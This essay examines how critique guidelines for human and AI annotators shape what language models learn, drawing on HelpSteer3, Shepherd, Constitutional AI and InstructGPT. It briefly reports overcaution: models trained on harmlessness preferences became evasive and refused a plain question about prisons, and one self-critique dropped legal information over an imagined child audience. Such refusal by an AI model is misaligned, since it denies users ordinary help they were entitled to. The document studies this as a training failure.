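# How guidelines for written critique shape what AI models learn to value

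## What critique guidelines are and how a critique reaches the model

A critique guideline is the set of written instructions an annotator follows when commenting on an AI model's answers. The annotator may be a person or another AI model. The guideline covers everything the annotator is given for the task, including definitions, examples, length rules and the fields of the form. The critique is a free-text comment on what is wrong with an answer, sometimes with praise or a proposed correction.

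Developers collect critiques because language models start their training by predicting text, which does not by itself produce a good assistant. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that a model at that stage tends to reproduce whatever its training text contained, including harmful and biased speech. Further training on judgments of the model's answers changes this. A property of an answer counts as a defect if the training process treats it as a reason to make such answers less likely. If the model then avoids that property across many situations, including ones no annotator ever saw, it has a learned value. The term describes a stable tendency and implies nothing about inner experience. Critique guidelines raise the concern that a model may also learn instruction bias, meaning patterns in the collected data that come from the guideline's wording or examples rather than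 from the task.

Most human annotators are contractors. OpenAI hired annotators by the hour and instructed them over Slack, according to Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. For a larger NVIDIA dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3*, recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries through two vendors, Scale AI and Translated, and asked for a relevant degree or work experience on science and coding tasks. The startup Mercor recruits experts in medicine, law and literature, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for the platform Outlier and its competitors,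 and reports that Outlier mostly does not pay for time spent in training and meetings. Unpaid training gives contractors some reason to skim a long guideline, so the instructions they apply can differ from the written ones.

### Critiques, ratings, preferences and rubrics

A critique is one of several kinds of feedback an annotator can give. *Bridging the Gap*, a 2023 survey of feedback for text generation by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, treats every kind as the result of a function *h*. The function takes an input and one or more outputs and returns feedback, which may be a number, a ranking, a piece of prose or a corrected text.

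An example from Saunders and colleagues shows how ratings, preferences, critiques and refinements differ. The passage is a story about a quiet king who does every job himself and turns out to be "Minecraft Steve", and the task is to summarise its setting. The model answered that the story takes place in a medieval kingdom. A rater might give this answer 4 out of 7, and a pairwise preference might put it below a rival summary, but neither judgment would include the reason. The critique in the dataset reads, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." The refinement is a rewritten answer that places the kingdom inside Minecraft.

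A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring an answer. Presence-based criteria reward an answer for containing something, such as the name of the game. Absence-based criteria reward it for avoiding something, such as claims that the story does not support. A verifier, usually a model, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. Whoever writes a rubric has to decide what matters before the verifier reads the answer, whereas a critic can still object to something nobody foresaw, if the guideline allows it.

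Real projects mix these forms. Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to rate every answer, rank the answers, and then write a series of critiques in rough order of importance. Each critique had a severity rating of minor, medium, major or critical, based on how much the problem should count against the answer. Each level was meant to be about twice as bad as the one before, so one critical flaw counted about as much as eight minor ones. For a time, labelers also sorted critiques using an issue taxonomy, a fixed list of categories: coverage, accuracy, coherence and other. In some rounds they marked which critiques were clearly helpful, to separate them from nitpicks, which are true but too minor to matter.

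### Four routes from annotation to behaviour

Training methods differ greatly in how much of a critique's text they keep. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges them on a spectrum, from those that train the model with the full critique in view to those that reduce the whole judgment to a single number. A model that sees the full text can pick up its topics and phrasing directly, but when only a number remains, a critique guideline can influence the model only by changing which answers score badly.

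The route that keeps most of the text is to train a critic model, which writes critiques itself. Saunders and colleagues did this by supervised fine-tuning. They gave the model a passage, a question and an answer, and trained it to produce the critique that a labeler had written. Their training set for summaries held 15,277 critiques and 31,279 yes-or-no labels for whether an answer had any flaw. The team obtained many of these labels by counting an original answer as flawless if and only if the labeler had written no critique of it, so an answer whose flaws the labeler overlooked went into training as an example of a flawless one. The team also remarked that a model trained this way is unlikely to produce critiques that no labeler would have written.

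A critique can change another model's answers only if a human judge reads it or a revision step uses it. In *HelpSteer3*, one model drafts an answer to a user, a second gives feedback and a third edits the draft, while the drafting model's weights stay the same. More recent work trains the critic on what its comments achieve. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes rewarding a critique only if it identifies a real weakness, the answering model follows it, and the revision improves on that point. This makes the critic depend less on how humans phrase their critiques, but the reward still requires a standard for what counts as a real weakness.

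Another route is to edit the answer using the critique and train on the result. Fernandes and colleagues describe an early version in which people wrote feedback on a model's summaries, a language model produced several refinements, and the model was fine-tuned on the refinement with the highest similarity score. This training used only the improved text, without the critique. Later methods keep the critique in the training context so that the model learns which fix goes with which complaint, though Tayal and colleagues warn that such a model may also learn to follow critiques that are wrong. *Natural Language Actor-Critic* (2025) applies the same idea to agents, which take actions as well as answer. A critic comments on a proposed action, the model refines the action in response, and fine-tuning moves the model towards the refined version.

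The *HelpSteer3* data show how closely edits can follow a guideline. The instructions for coding tasks encouraged annotators to say whether the code had enough comments and followed good practice. Separate annotators then edited the answers according to that feedback. Edited coding answers were 782 characters longer on average, compared with 34 for general tasks, while answers to science and multilingual tasks became slightly shorter. Wang and colleagues think the coding answers probably grew because editors added comments and explanation, or code for edge cases that the original had missed. There was no comparison group with different instructions, so it is unclear how much of the growth the guideline caused, but the pattern is what one would expect if the guideline caused a good part of it. The team also worked to keep editors faithful to the feedback. Early on, many had made changes based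 on their own opinions, and the team used these edits as negative examples for training the edit model.

The route with the largest literature turns judgments into a reward. Annotators compare or score answers, a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning then pushes the answering model towards answers with high predicted scores. Fernandes and colleagues write the ideal version as

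θ* = argmax over θ of E[ *h*(*x*, *M*θ(*x*)) ]

where *M*θ is the model with parameters θ, *x* is an input drawn from some distribution, E is the average over those inputs, and *h* is the human feedback as a score. A guideline acts on *h*. Changing the instructions changes the quantity that training maximises, even when the prompts, the annotators and the algorithm stay the same.

Written critiques can make this reward more specific. *RLBFF* (2025), also from NVIDIA, extracts principles with yes-or-no answers from written feedback, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no", and trains a reward model to decide whether an answer satisfies a given principle. Users can later supply their own principles, but the training data can only contain those that some annotator wrote about. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) addresses the problem that a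 judging model rewarded only for picking the better of two answers can guess right with a bad argument. It proposes rewarding the model for producing critiques that resemble human ones, which works better on the paper's benchmarks than training on outcomes alone. This makes resemblance to the annotators' critiques an explicit target, so the author of the annotators' guidelines has about as direct an influence on the reward as possible. Rubrics also shape the reward, since the verifier's decisions are weighted and combined into the score.

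The last route is red-teaming, which means deliberately probing a model to bring out harmful or unwanted behaviour so that developers can measure or correct it. A successful probe produces a record of a bad exchange. To become safety training data, that record needs a label, a better answer, or a ranking below a safer alternative. Fernandes and colleagues give two examples of how safety judgments enter training. The developers of LaMDA, a Google dialogue model, collected feedback on whether its replies violated a set of safety objectives and fine-tuned it on the result. Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind wrote explicit rules, asked people whether dialogues broke them, and fine-tuned on the dialogues that complied. Instructions affect this kind of data when red-teamers choose where to probe and again when someone decides whether what they found counts as a violation. If the rules for that decision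 don't cover a harm, it can drop out of the training data even if a red-teamer found it.

### A model of noticing and reporting

All four routes start from what annotators wrote down. What they wrote down depends on what was in the answers, but also on attention and on rules about reporting. A simple model, offered only as an illustration, separates these:

reported frequency = true frequency × chance of noticing × chance of writing it down

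In this invented example, a batch of answers contains 40 false claims and 40 missing caveats. The guideline names false claims, so annotators notice 80% of those and 20% of the missing caveats. They write down everything they notice, so they report 32 false claims and 8 missing caveats. If the guideline named missing caveats instead, they would report 8 false claims and 32 missing caveats in the same answers.

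The last factor can also skew the counts. If annotators dismiss half the missing caveats they notice as nitpicks and leave them out, the 8 reports become 4. No one can recover the true frequency from the reports alone, because 32 reports could come from 40 cases with an 80% chance of noticing each one, or from 160 cases with a 20% chance. Telling these apart requires an independent check, such as planting a known number of flaws. Missed flaws can also end up in the training data. Suppose each defect in the first example is in a separate answer, and the developer treats every answer without a critique as flawless. Then 32 answers with missing caveats and 8 with false claims enter the training data as good ones.

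There is evidence that noticing flaws is a bottleneck. Saunders and colleagues asked labelers to find flaws in summaries, and those who were shown critiques from a model found about 50% more. The summaries were no worse, so the labelers must have noticed more flaws or written more of them down, and a ready-made critique makes both easier. A companion test points more firmly to noticing. It used answers that people had written to be misleading, each with a known intended flaw, and assisted labelers found that flaw 50% more often. Most of the critiques in the assisted condition came straight from the model, and these alone were about as many as unassisted labelers found in total. The assisted labelers therefore contributed perhaps half as many critiques of their own as they would have without help. Some of that drop may be overlap, since they didn't need to rewrite critiques they had already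 been shown, but it is also possible that the suggestions made them pay less attention to other flaws. The experiment varied whether labelers saw suggestions, not the instructions they received, so it did not test guidelines directly.

The formula has no term for false reports, and naming a defect may well lead annotators to see it where it isn't. It also counts every report equally, regardless of severity. It covers only the annotations, so whether a skew in the reports persists after training has to be measured on the trained model.

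### Whether steering is a fault

Whether the 32-to-8 split is an error depends on the annotators' role, and Coyne distinguishes three possible roles.

On the extension account, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them freely. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, whose developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They also soft-rejected candidate annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On this account, the whole purpose of guidelines is to steer annotators. A 32-to-8 split is fine if the designers care that much more about false claims than about missing caveats. It can be a mistake if they named false claims only as an example and would have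 been equally unhappy about both.

On the evidence account, annotators tell designers something they don't already know, such as whether a dosage is correct or what a community finds offensive. Coyne places early Anthropic work on helpful and harmless assistants here, because its developers let crowdworkers interpret those words as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement. On this account, steering annotators usually contaminates the evidence, because a judgment that came from the guideline is evidence only about the guideline. The model above implies a partial exception. Telling an expert to check dosages makes them more likely to notice a real error, so each report may be just as sound while the overall counts become less representative.

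Under the authority account, annotators have the right to settle the question because they are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to defer to them. Coyne calls such a group a "mini-legislature". A guideline that told the group which defects matter would take away the decision it exists to make. Few annotator pools could qualify, partly because representative samples are expensive.

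Each account calls for a differently worded question to annotators. "Which best fits company policy?" suits extension. "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" suits the account in which annotators provide evidence. Asking whether the system should be able to produce an output at all suits the account in which they have a say. Instructions in practice are often vaguer. InstructGPT's labelers had to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne argues that a labeler could not tell from this whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own view. The resulting data would mix all three. Coyne suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, but says that the effect of instructions on how annotators approach their task still needs empirical study.

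Coyne recommends that we stop looking for one account that fits everything. Tone can follow the designers' preferences. Factual accuracy calls for evidence from people who know the subject, and offensiveness for evidence about what the community thinks. On political controversy, Coyne would give the public a binding say. The same guideline may cover all four, so a sentence that is appropriate in its section on tone could be a fault in its section on politics. Another argument for extension is that responsibility stays visibly with the developer. In the opposite case, which Coyne calls misattribution, a company presents its model's behaviour as the verdict of independent people after its own instructions did much to produce that verdict. An outsider could detect this only by reading the instructions.

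### What outsiders can read

Research datasets are the best source of information about critique guidelines. The papers by Saunders and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both describe in some detail what annotators had to do, including the form fields and prescribed opening phrases, and both teams released data that outsiders can compare with the description. Much of what people know about critique guidelines comes from projects like these, which may not resemble the ones behind commercial products.

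Laboratories publish only some of their guidelines. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version), a public account of how the company wants its models to behave, says that it "may not include every detail" but is fully consistent with the intended behaviour. It describes how models should behave and is separate from the instructions that contractors receive. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, including whether a developer discloses the instructions it gives for its main sources of human-generated data. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 the year before (on a partly different set of indicators), and training data was among the most opaque topics.

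Some guidelines are public only because they leaked. Scale AI managed client projects in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* relays a Business Insider investigation of 85 such documents and reports at least seven confidential instruction manuals for work on Google's chatbot Bard. Futurism reports that the magazine Inc. uncovered safety guidelines from Surge AI, a company that hires contractors to train commercial models. The guidelines were last updated in July 2024 and cover topics such as medical advice and hate speech. After a breach at Mercor in spring 2026, Meta suspended its work with the company, and The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes the exposed training methods as possibly the industry's most closely guarded secrets. A leaked manual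 is good evidence of what some contractors had to read at a certain date, but it rarely comes with the annotations they produced, which outsiders would need to check what difference the manual made.

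## Wording the request for critique

In the invented example with 32 false claims and 8 missing caveats, the guideline named one defect outright. Most real requests instead describe a good critique or a good answer, and annotators infer from the description which faults are worth reporting.

### What developers have asked for

In OpenAI's 2022 project, Saunders and colleagues wanted critiques to be "as specific as possible" and discouraged remarks like "This answer could be better". Each critique also had to be "relatively atomic", so labelers could not combine unrelated problems. Along with the rule to put the most important critique first, these requirements favour faults that a labeler can point to, such as a wrong name or a missing event, over faults spread across a whole answer. Suppose a summary of a divorce lists four of the husband's complaints and one of the wife's. Every sentence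 is true, and a labeler could object to each missing complaint separately, but the real problem is the slant, and pointing that out sounds a lot like a broad remark. The request also did not specify whom a flaw had to matter to.

A later step in the same project mostly didn't account for importance. Labelers judged whether each model-written critique pointed to a legitimate shortcoming, yes or no, and a model learned to predict their judgments. A nitpick can pass that test as easily as a critical flaw. Saunders and colleagues later suspected that their model might be favouring nitpicks over severe problems, as one would expect given the question they asked labelers.

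In *Shepherd*, Wang, Yu and colleagues at Meta (2023) describe a critic model of the same name. They told its annotators to "ignore the minor mistakes", such as missing punctuation, and concentrate on critical ones. They defined critical errors as those whose correction would give "a mostly correct answer". An annotator can test for this by mentally fixing the error and checking whether the answer is then mostly correct.

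The Shepherd annotators could see the correct answer. Most of the tasks were reasoning questions with a known solution, and annotators had to rely on the supplied answer for matters of fact instead of looking things up. This makes any departure from that answer easy to notice. Annotators have little reason to comment on qualities the answer doesn't settle, such as whether a child could follow the explanation. They could report an error in the supplied answer only by flagging the example.

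Giving critique writers the correct answer can also cause problems if the model being trained doesn't see it. People wrote critiques for Shepherd with the correct answer beside them, but the training examples included only the question, an answer to it and the feedback. Shepherd may therefore have learned to sound certain about errors it could not detect. It would be hard to trace this false certainty to the guideline, because the Shepherd team also trained the model on critiques from Stack Exchange and Reddit.

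For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA made a much broader request, asking annotators to comment on an answer's "overall helpfulness". Every comment had to begin "The response is [grade] helpful", using one of five grades from "not" to "perfectly". The team used the grades to discard outliers, keeping the three comments per answer that agreed most. They discouraged harsh comments about small things through the procedure rather than the wording, by showing annotators two answers to the same prompt before the comments became final.

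With a fixed opening like this, annotators commit to a verdict and then write reasons for it, which can be praise as easily as criticism. The feedback model trained on these comments often described an answer's quality without suggesting any change. The edit model usually received three comments, and the team estimated that about two of them were useful for editing. So the team generated more comments and kept those with the most words like "however" and "lack". Asking for faults would probably have produced a larger share of usable criticism, but also more invented criticism.

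Lambert (2023), in *Comparison Labeling Instructions*, left even more to the annotator. He asked annotators to rate paired answers, without writing critiques, and defined helpful as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". He did list two failures: promising to do the task without doing it, and drifting into an unrequested dialogue between a human and an AI. He adapted his guideline partly from the InstructGPT guidelines but left out their requirements that answers be truthful and harmless, so an annotator who prefers a confident falsehood is still following his instructions.

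The most recent wording comes from leaked guides for contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's replies to real users. Cox (2026) reported on the guides for the news site 404 Media in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*. According to one guide, an excellent reply shows an understanding of what the user wants, helps accurately, and is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Contractors read the user's message and summarise what they think the user wants before judging the replies. The summary probably makes it easy to spot when ChatGPT has misread the request.

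The leaked documents also show contractors steering ChatGPT away from sycophancy and from presenting itself as human. A Chinese account, 快科技's *你和AI的聊天记录被人看光了！官方承认 删了也没用* (2026), gives more detail, though it is second-hand. Reviewers look for an AI-sounding tone, condescension and too many emoji. ChatGPT may say that it found some information, but not that it knows how something feels. Saying so is one of the most common ways people show warmth, so the reviewer has to look for warmth elsewhere, and the word "appropriately" gives little guidance on where. One reviewer complained that the guides change often and contradict themselves. No published evidence connects any of this wording to ChatGPT's behaviour.

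### When the annotator is a model

When a language model writes the critiques, the request is a prompt. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) had an Anthropic model answer a provocative question, criticise its answer, and then revise it. Each request for criticism was drawn at random from a list of sixteen. They repeated the criticism and revision up to four times per question and trained a model on the revisions.

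The sixteen requests differ in how much they assume. Some assume the response is harmful, as in "Identify specific ways in which the assistant's last response is harmful". About half ask whether there is a problem, so the model can answer no. Four ask for "the strongest argument", which makes the model act as a prosecutor. Only one asks about a good quality, whether the response is thoughtful and empathetic, like something "a sensitive friend or therapist might say". Two also ask for harmful assumptions in what the user wrote, so the model critiques the user too.

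One published example shows how much the critique request drawn can determine which defect the model finds. The user asks how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. The model first gives tips, then criticizes them and revises its answer to advise against theft and suggest food banks. Its second critique calls this answer perfect. The third is that the answer should mention that theft is illegal, which it already does. The fourth is that discussing illegality "may be too intense for young children", and the next revision leaves the law out. Nobody in the conversation had mentioned a child. Only one of the sixteen critique requests does, so it very probably produced this critique, which left an adult with a less informative answer.

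Bai and colleagues found that the critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but that the revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. When they skipped the critique and asked for a revision directly, small models did worse, while large ones did not change noticeably. Each revision request repeats much of the wording of its critique request (such as "remove any and all harmful, unethical, racist" content), so a large model can apparently revise just as well from the revision request alone. Someone auditing such a pipeline should read both requests.

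These experiments give little evidence on whether to word a principle positively or negatively, or how general to make it. The team varied the number of principles and saw no significant effect on harmlessness scores. The requests differ from one another in several ways at once, and because they were drawn at random, the results average over those differences. In a later stage, where a model chose the better of two answers, the team reworded some principles so that the model would avoid "preachy" or "overly-reactive" answers. This seemed to improve behaviour, though the team judged that by reading samples.

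### Which aim comes first

Annotators can get stuck when two of the qualities named in a request conflict, even if the request names all the right ones. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe how they handled this for InstructGPT. They told labelers to put helpfulness first when judging training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, "since this is what we really care about".

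The evaluation rule had an exception. Labelers had to prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not in a high-stakes area such as medical or legal advice. Suppose a user asks how to repaint a kitchen. One answer covers every step but gets a drying time slightly wrong, and another is accurate but too brief to follow. Labelers would choose the first answer under the training rule, and also under the evaluation rule because it meets all three conditions. If the user instead asks how long to wait between doses of a medicine, labelers would still choose the fuller answer under the training rule, but the accurate one under the evaluation rule. Labelers had to decide for themselves what "much" and "slightly" meant.

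The developers chose this difference because putting harmlessness first in training would have required them to decide what the model should refuse. The acceptable risk varies between applications, and they worried that a model might generalise too far and refuse innocent requests. But the reward model learned from the training judgments. If it scored a full answer above an accurate one, it had learned the preference labelers were told to apply, and the result then counted as a fault in the evaluation.

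Anthropic's experience with evasive models comes closer to showing an effect on a learned value. In an earlier project, the company had asked workers to choose the more harmless of two answers. A refusal does no obvious harm, so workers tend to choose it. Bai and colleagues think this "likely produced a significant amount of data favoring evasiveness", and the models trained on that data did become evasive. One model's response to a question about why prisons are full of Black and Brown people was "Sorry, I cannot respond to this content".

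For the evaluations in *Constitutional AI*, the team told workers to prefer a thoughtful answer to an evasive one if both were similarly harmless. Under this rule, the harmlessness scores of the model trained on the old data fell in the later stages of training, and the team suspects the model was becoming more evasive. They note that the evasiveness may also have come from requiring the earlier workers to pick the more harmful answer at each step of the conversation. Scores are also hard to compare with those from the earlier project because the company had switched to a different supplier of workers. The old wording is still a good explanation for the evasiveness, but nobody collected the same data under both wordings and trained a model on each.

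### The code comments in HelpSteer3

The growth of edited code in HelpSteer3 can be examined in full because the guideline, the edits and the trained models are all documented. Coding annotators received an extra instruction on code comments and best practice, for which the team referred to Google's guidance. The table shows average lengths in characters and percentages calculated from those averages.

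| Task | Edited answers | Original | Edited | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 4,848 | 1,715 | 1,749 | +34 (+2%) |
| STEM | 1,196 | 1,609 | 1,582 | −28 (−2%) |
| Coding | 3,548 | 2,244 | 3,026 | +782 (+35%) |
| Multilingual | 4,869 | 1,141 | 1,050 | −91 (−8%) |

The wording of the coding instruction would tend to lengthen answers, because it draws attention to missing comments, editors were told to do what the feedback recommended, and adding comments takes up space. Coding answers grew far more even in proportion to their original length, so the fact that they started out longer doesn't explain the difference. The source of the prompts doesn't explain it either. The multilingual prompts came from the same collection of user conversations as the coding prompts, while the general and STEM prompts came from a different one, yet the multilingual answers shrank. Editors also don't lengthen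 text by habit. When editors of general and STEM answers ignored the feedback and followed their own opinions, the answers became 122 characters shorter on average, perhaps because deleting is less work than writing.

But Wang and colleagues never varied the instruction, and code differs from prose in other ways. An editor can add a comment to a program or handle another case without changing the rest, whereas correcting an essay often means replacing a sentence. The team's example of an added case is making a solution work on Windows as well as Unix, which a good reviewer might ask for unprompted. Many programmers also care about comments without being told to, and the code annotators had relevant degrees or software experience. These annotators had more concrete faults to report, and their feedback was longer, at 519 characters compared with 438 for general tasks.

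The released data could help test the wording explanation. One could count how often the feedback mentions code comments and measure how much of the growth consists of comment lines. If most of the 782 characters were extra program logic, the wording explanation would be much weaker. If most were comments, these annotators might still have asked for them without the extra sentence. Testing that would require giving the sentence to a random half of the coding annotators and leaving everything else unchanged.

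On a general test of conversation, NVIDIA's feedback and edit models lengthened one model's answers from an average of about 2,200 characters to 2,614. When the team instead prompted that model to criticise and edit its own answers, the average reached 3,587. Longer answers therefore don't show the guideline's influence. A better test would compare the number of comments per line of code in models trained with and without the instruction.

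### Examples inside guidelines

Annotators also learn things from a guideline's examples that the writer never meant to teach. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) looked for this instruction bias in 14 benchmarks of language understanding. Crowdworkers had written the benchmark questions after reading instructions with an average of about eight examples. For each benchmark, the researchers found the most common word pattern in the examples, such as "how long", and searched for it in the crowdworkers' questions.

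On average, 73% of a benchmark's examples shared its dominant pattern, as did about 60% of the collected questions. In a benchmark on the duration of events, all three examples asked "how long", and so did 88% of the questions in the test set. The crowdworkers sometimes exaggerated the pattern. In the benchmark Quoref, 36% of the examples asked for the name of a person or thing, but 57% of the training questions did.

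Some of this could reflect the task, since "how long" is a natural way to ask about duration. To check, the researchers asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 68% of the questions written with examples and 38% of those written without, and the name pattern appeared in 32% and 8%. The test was tiny, but both differences are large. Since "how long" was common even without examples, the task accounts for a good part of the duration pattern.

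Parmar and colleagues then trained models only on questions that fit the pattern and tested them on questions that did not. The worst failure was on DROP, a benchmark of numerical reasoning about text, where the pattern was "how many" followed by words like "yards" or "field goals". The model scored 75.7 on questions that fit the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. A model trained on the full data scored 78.9 on the questions that did not fit, so difficulty alone does not explain the low score.

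The team concluded that larger models are generally less sensitive to the bias. Among Google's T5 models, scores on questions outside the pattern were 24.5% lower for the smaller model and 8.3% lower for the larger one. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of size because only the smaller model's average includes DROP. Without DROP, the smaller model's gap is about 16%. Among the BART models, the gap was 28% for the smaller model and 22% for the larger one, so size helped much less.

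This finding may not transfer directly to critique, because the crowdworkers were writing questions and the models failed at a skill rather than acquiring a value. Still, the same mechanism could easily affect critiques. Seven of the nine examples of good critiques in the Shepherd guideline contain the phrase "candidate output". That repetition does little harm, but it would matter more if the examples pointed out the same type of fault, because annotators might look for that type first.

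Chiang and Lee (2022) varied the wording of a request in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*. They gave hand-picked crowdworkers 100 film reviews and 100 common-sense questions, each with a known answer, and asked them to mark the words that mattered for that answer. Three people annotated each text under each of seven sets of instructions.

Replacing a phrase with a near-synonym had no consistent effect. When the request changed from words that "support" the answer to words "critical for predicting" it, the share of words that workers marked fell from 36% to 29% in the reviews but rose from 32% to 43% in the questions. Giving workers a test to apply had a larger effect. Those told to mark a word only if removing it would lower their confidence in the answer marked about 20% in both sets, less than under any other wording. On the reviews, they also agreed with each other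 more than workers given any other wording did.

Examples changed what people marked without making them agree more. Workers whose examples highlighted whole phrases marked 45% of the words in the reviews, against 36% for those whose examples highlighted only single key words. The instructions also affected which method looked best when Chiang and Lee compared several methods for explaining a model's decisions with the human markings. Integrated Gradient came first under the removal test, but it ranked below two others when the markings came from workers who had seen whole phrases highlighted. An evaluation built on one guideline can therefore favour methods whose output resembles what that guideline asks for.

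### Choosing between wordings

Whether a request should assume that an answer has faults or ask if it has any depends on how the critique will be used. A pipeline that trains only on revised answers can tolerate some false accusations, as Anthropic's did, so a request that assumes a fault may be worth using despite them. If the critiques themselves train a critic model, each invented fault teaches it to invent more, so opening the request with "discuss whether" is safer.

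Naming a specific fault makes sense when missing it would have serious consequences, or when a general term would leave annotators guessing. InstructGPT first asked labelers whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because they had to speculate too much about how people would use the answer. It asked instead about specific content, such as sexual content or contempt for a protected group. A general request like NVIDIA's is better for learning what annotators care about without prompting. A request that names a fault should also say how much is enough. "Sufficient comments" sets no upper limit, so it alerts annotators to code with too few comments but not to code with too many.

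A request for critique can also name either faults or virtues to look for. Faults are usually easier to check for, but an answer that says almost nothing can be free of them, and Anthropic's evasive models seem to have been rewarded for such answers. Asking for a virtue like "thoughtful" rules out empty answers but leaves far more to taste. Anthropic combined the two in its later evaluations by asking for harmless answers and penalising evasive ones, which seems the better default.

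The highlighting experiment suggests that a vague word like "important" or "critical" is better defined by a test annotators can apply than by a set of examples. Shepherd's definition of a critical error is such a test. Examples are still useful for showing the form of a good critique. One example in Shepherd showed annotators that "48/2=24" is a bad critique of a wrong calculation because it corrects the error without explaining it. To keep annotators from also copying the content of the examples, Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each person a different random sample from a growing pool of varied examples.

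Priority rules should be the same in training and evaluation unless the developer can explain why they differ, as InstructGPT's developers did. Storing the guideline version with every annotation also helps, because guidelines change during a project, often for good reasons. Developers can then easily check whether the complaints in the data changed on the same day as the wording, which would be a first sign that the wording is responsible.

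## Setting how long a critique must be and when none is needed

Most guidelines control how much annotators write as well as what they look for. A guideline may set a minimum or maximum length, or let annotators report that an answer has no fault worth mentioning. Each of these rules can change which problems end up in the data, even if the request for critique stays the same.

### Three length rules and what people wrote

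For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA asked annotators for comments of 2 to 10 sentences, or 50 to 250 words. The comments averaged 438 characters, roughly 70 words, which is near the minimum. Those on multilingual answers averaged only 339 characters, perhaps 55 words, so a fair number probably fell below the minimum. The team thinks these annotators had less to write because multilingual prompts tended to be straightforward and needed little fact-checking.

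*Speak to your Parser* (Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah, 2020) instead set a maximum length of 15 tokens (roughly, words). Its annotators corrected a program that translates questions into SQL, a language for querying databases. They didn't know SQL, so they read a plain-English list of the program's steps and described what to change. The team wanted edits like "Return capacity in place of height" and set the limit to discourage annotators from explaining how to answer the whole question. The finished feedback, which includes paraphrases by a second group of annotators, averaged 13 to 14 tokens, close to the limit.

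*Help Me Write a Story* (Rashkin, Clark and colleagues, 2025), a study of feedback on very short stories, let annotators write "n/a" if they saw nothing wrong. Comments averaged 56.5 characters, about ten words. That average probably includes the "n/a" entries, because the number of comments almost exactly matches the number of tasks. The comments were also partly a warm-up to make annotators read each story before judging a model's feedback on it.

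The three tasks are too different for these averages to show what the rules did, but the individual comments are more informative.

### What each rule does to the mix

Suppose an answer has one serious error that takes 15 words to describe. If the guideline requires at least 50 words, the annotator needs 35 more. They can usefully explain the error in more detail, or they can pad the critique with praise, nitpicks or faults they don't really believe in. Padding mostly dilutes the critique if the guideline accepts praise, but nitpicks and invented faults become more likely if it accepts only criticism.

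An example from HelpSteer3 shows the milder form of this. The user had typed only "Tourism marriage", and the model explained destination weddings. Three annotators wrote comments of 52, 56 and 59 words. One graded the answer perfectly helpful and then listed what it contained. Another graded it mostly helpful without naming a fault. The only complaint in the three comments was a nitpick, that "unique experiences" did not deserve its own bullet point. The editor deleted the bullet point anyway, and the shorter answer became an example of a good edit.

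A word limit makes annotators choose what to mention, and if they choose by importance, they drop the nitpicks first. But Elgohary and colleagues also told annotators to mention every mistake, which is hard to do in 15 words when there are many. In a sample of 200 comments, 81.5% fully described the correction, 13.5% described part of it, and 5% just restated the question. The incomplete comments mostly concerned queries that were far from correct, so a fixed limit may lose the most information about the worst answers. The limit can't explain every incomplete comment, though. When one program mixed up the years of motor races with the latitudes of circuits, the annotator wrote only "You should use races table", ten words under the limit. The team collected no feedback without the limit, so it is also unclear whether the limit is why so few annotators restated the question.

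An opt-out removes the pressure to invent faults, but it also gives annotators an easy way to finish. It worked well for Elgohary and colleagues, whose instructions said that something was wrong with the steps but let annotators tick a box if all the steps were correct. Annotators recognised 96.4% of the 427 correct examples that the team had mixed in. They also ticked the box for 279 examples that the team had counted as wrong, and inspection showed that they were right about 95.5% of those. Correctness was fairly easy to check, and the team paid by the hour, so annotators earned no more by ticking the box quickly.

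Models used an opt-out much less reliably in the story study. Rashkin and colleagues told eight models to write "The text is perfect as-is" if a story had no problems. They had damaged three quarters of the stories by deleting a sentence, swapping two sentences, or translating the story into German and back ten times, so a model that used the phrase at random would be right 25% of the time. The best model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, was right 52% of the time when it used the phrase. GPT-4 was right 40% of the time, and the smallest model, Bloomz 7B, did no better than chance. Overall, the models called 23% of the undamaged stories perfect, compared with 21% of those missing a sentence, 15% of those with swapped sentences, and 13% of those damaged by translation. Models given an opt-out may therefore overlook omissions more often than visible errors.

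The models also used the opt-out twice as often (24% of the time instead of 12%) when the prompt included two examples of feedback, one of which used it. Even people disagree about whether a story has no problems. Of all the questions the team asked its human judges, they agreed least on whether a story that a model had called perfect was fine as it was.

### When silence counts as approval

In OpenAI's 2022 project, Saunders and colleagues treated an answer without a critique as flawless. They required at least one critique for any answer that a labeler rated below 7 out of 7.

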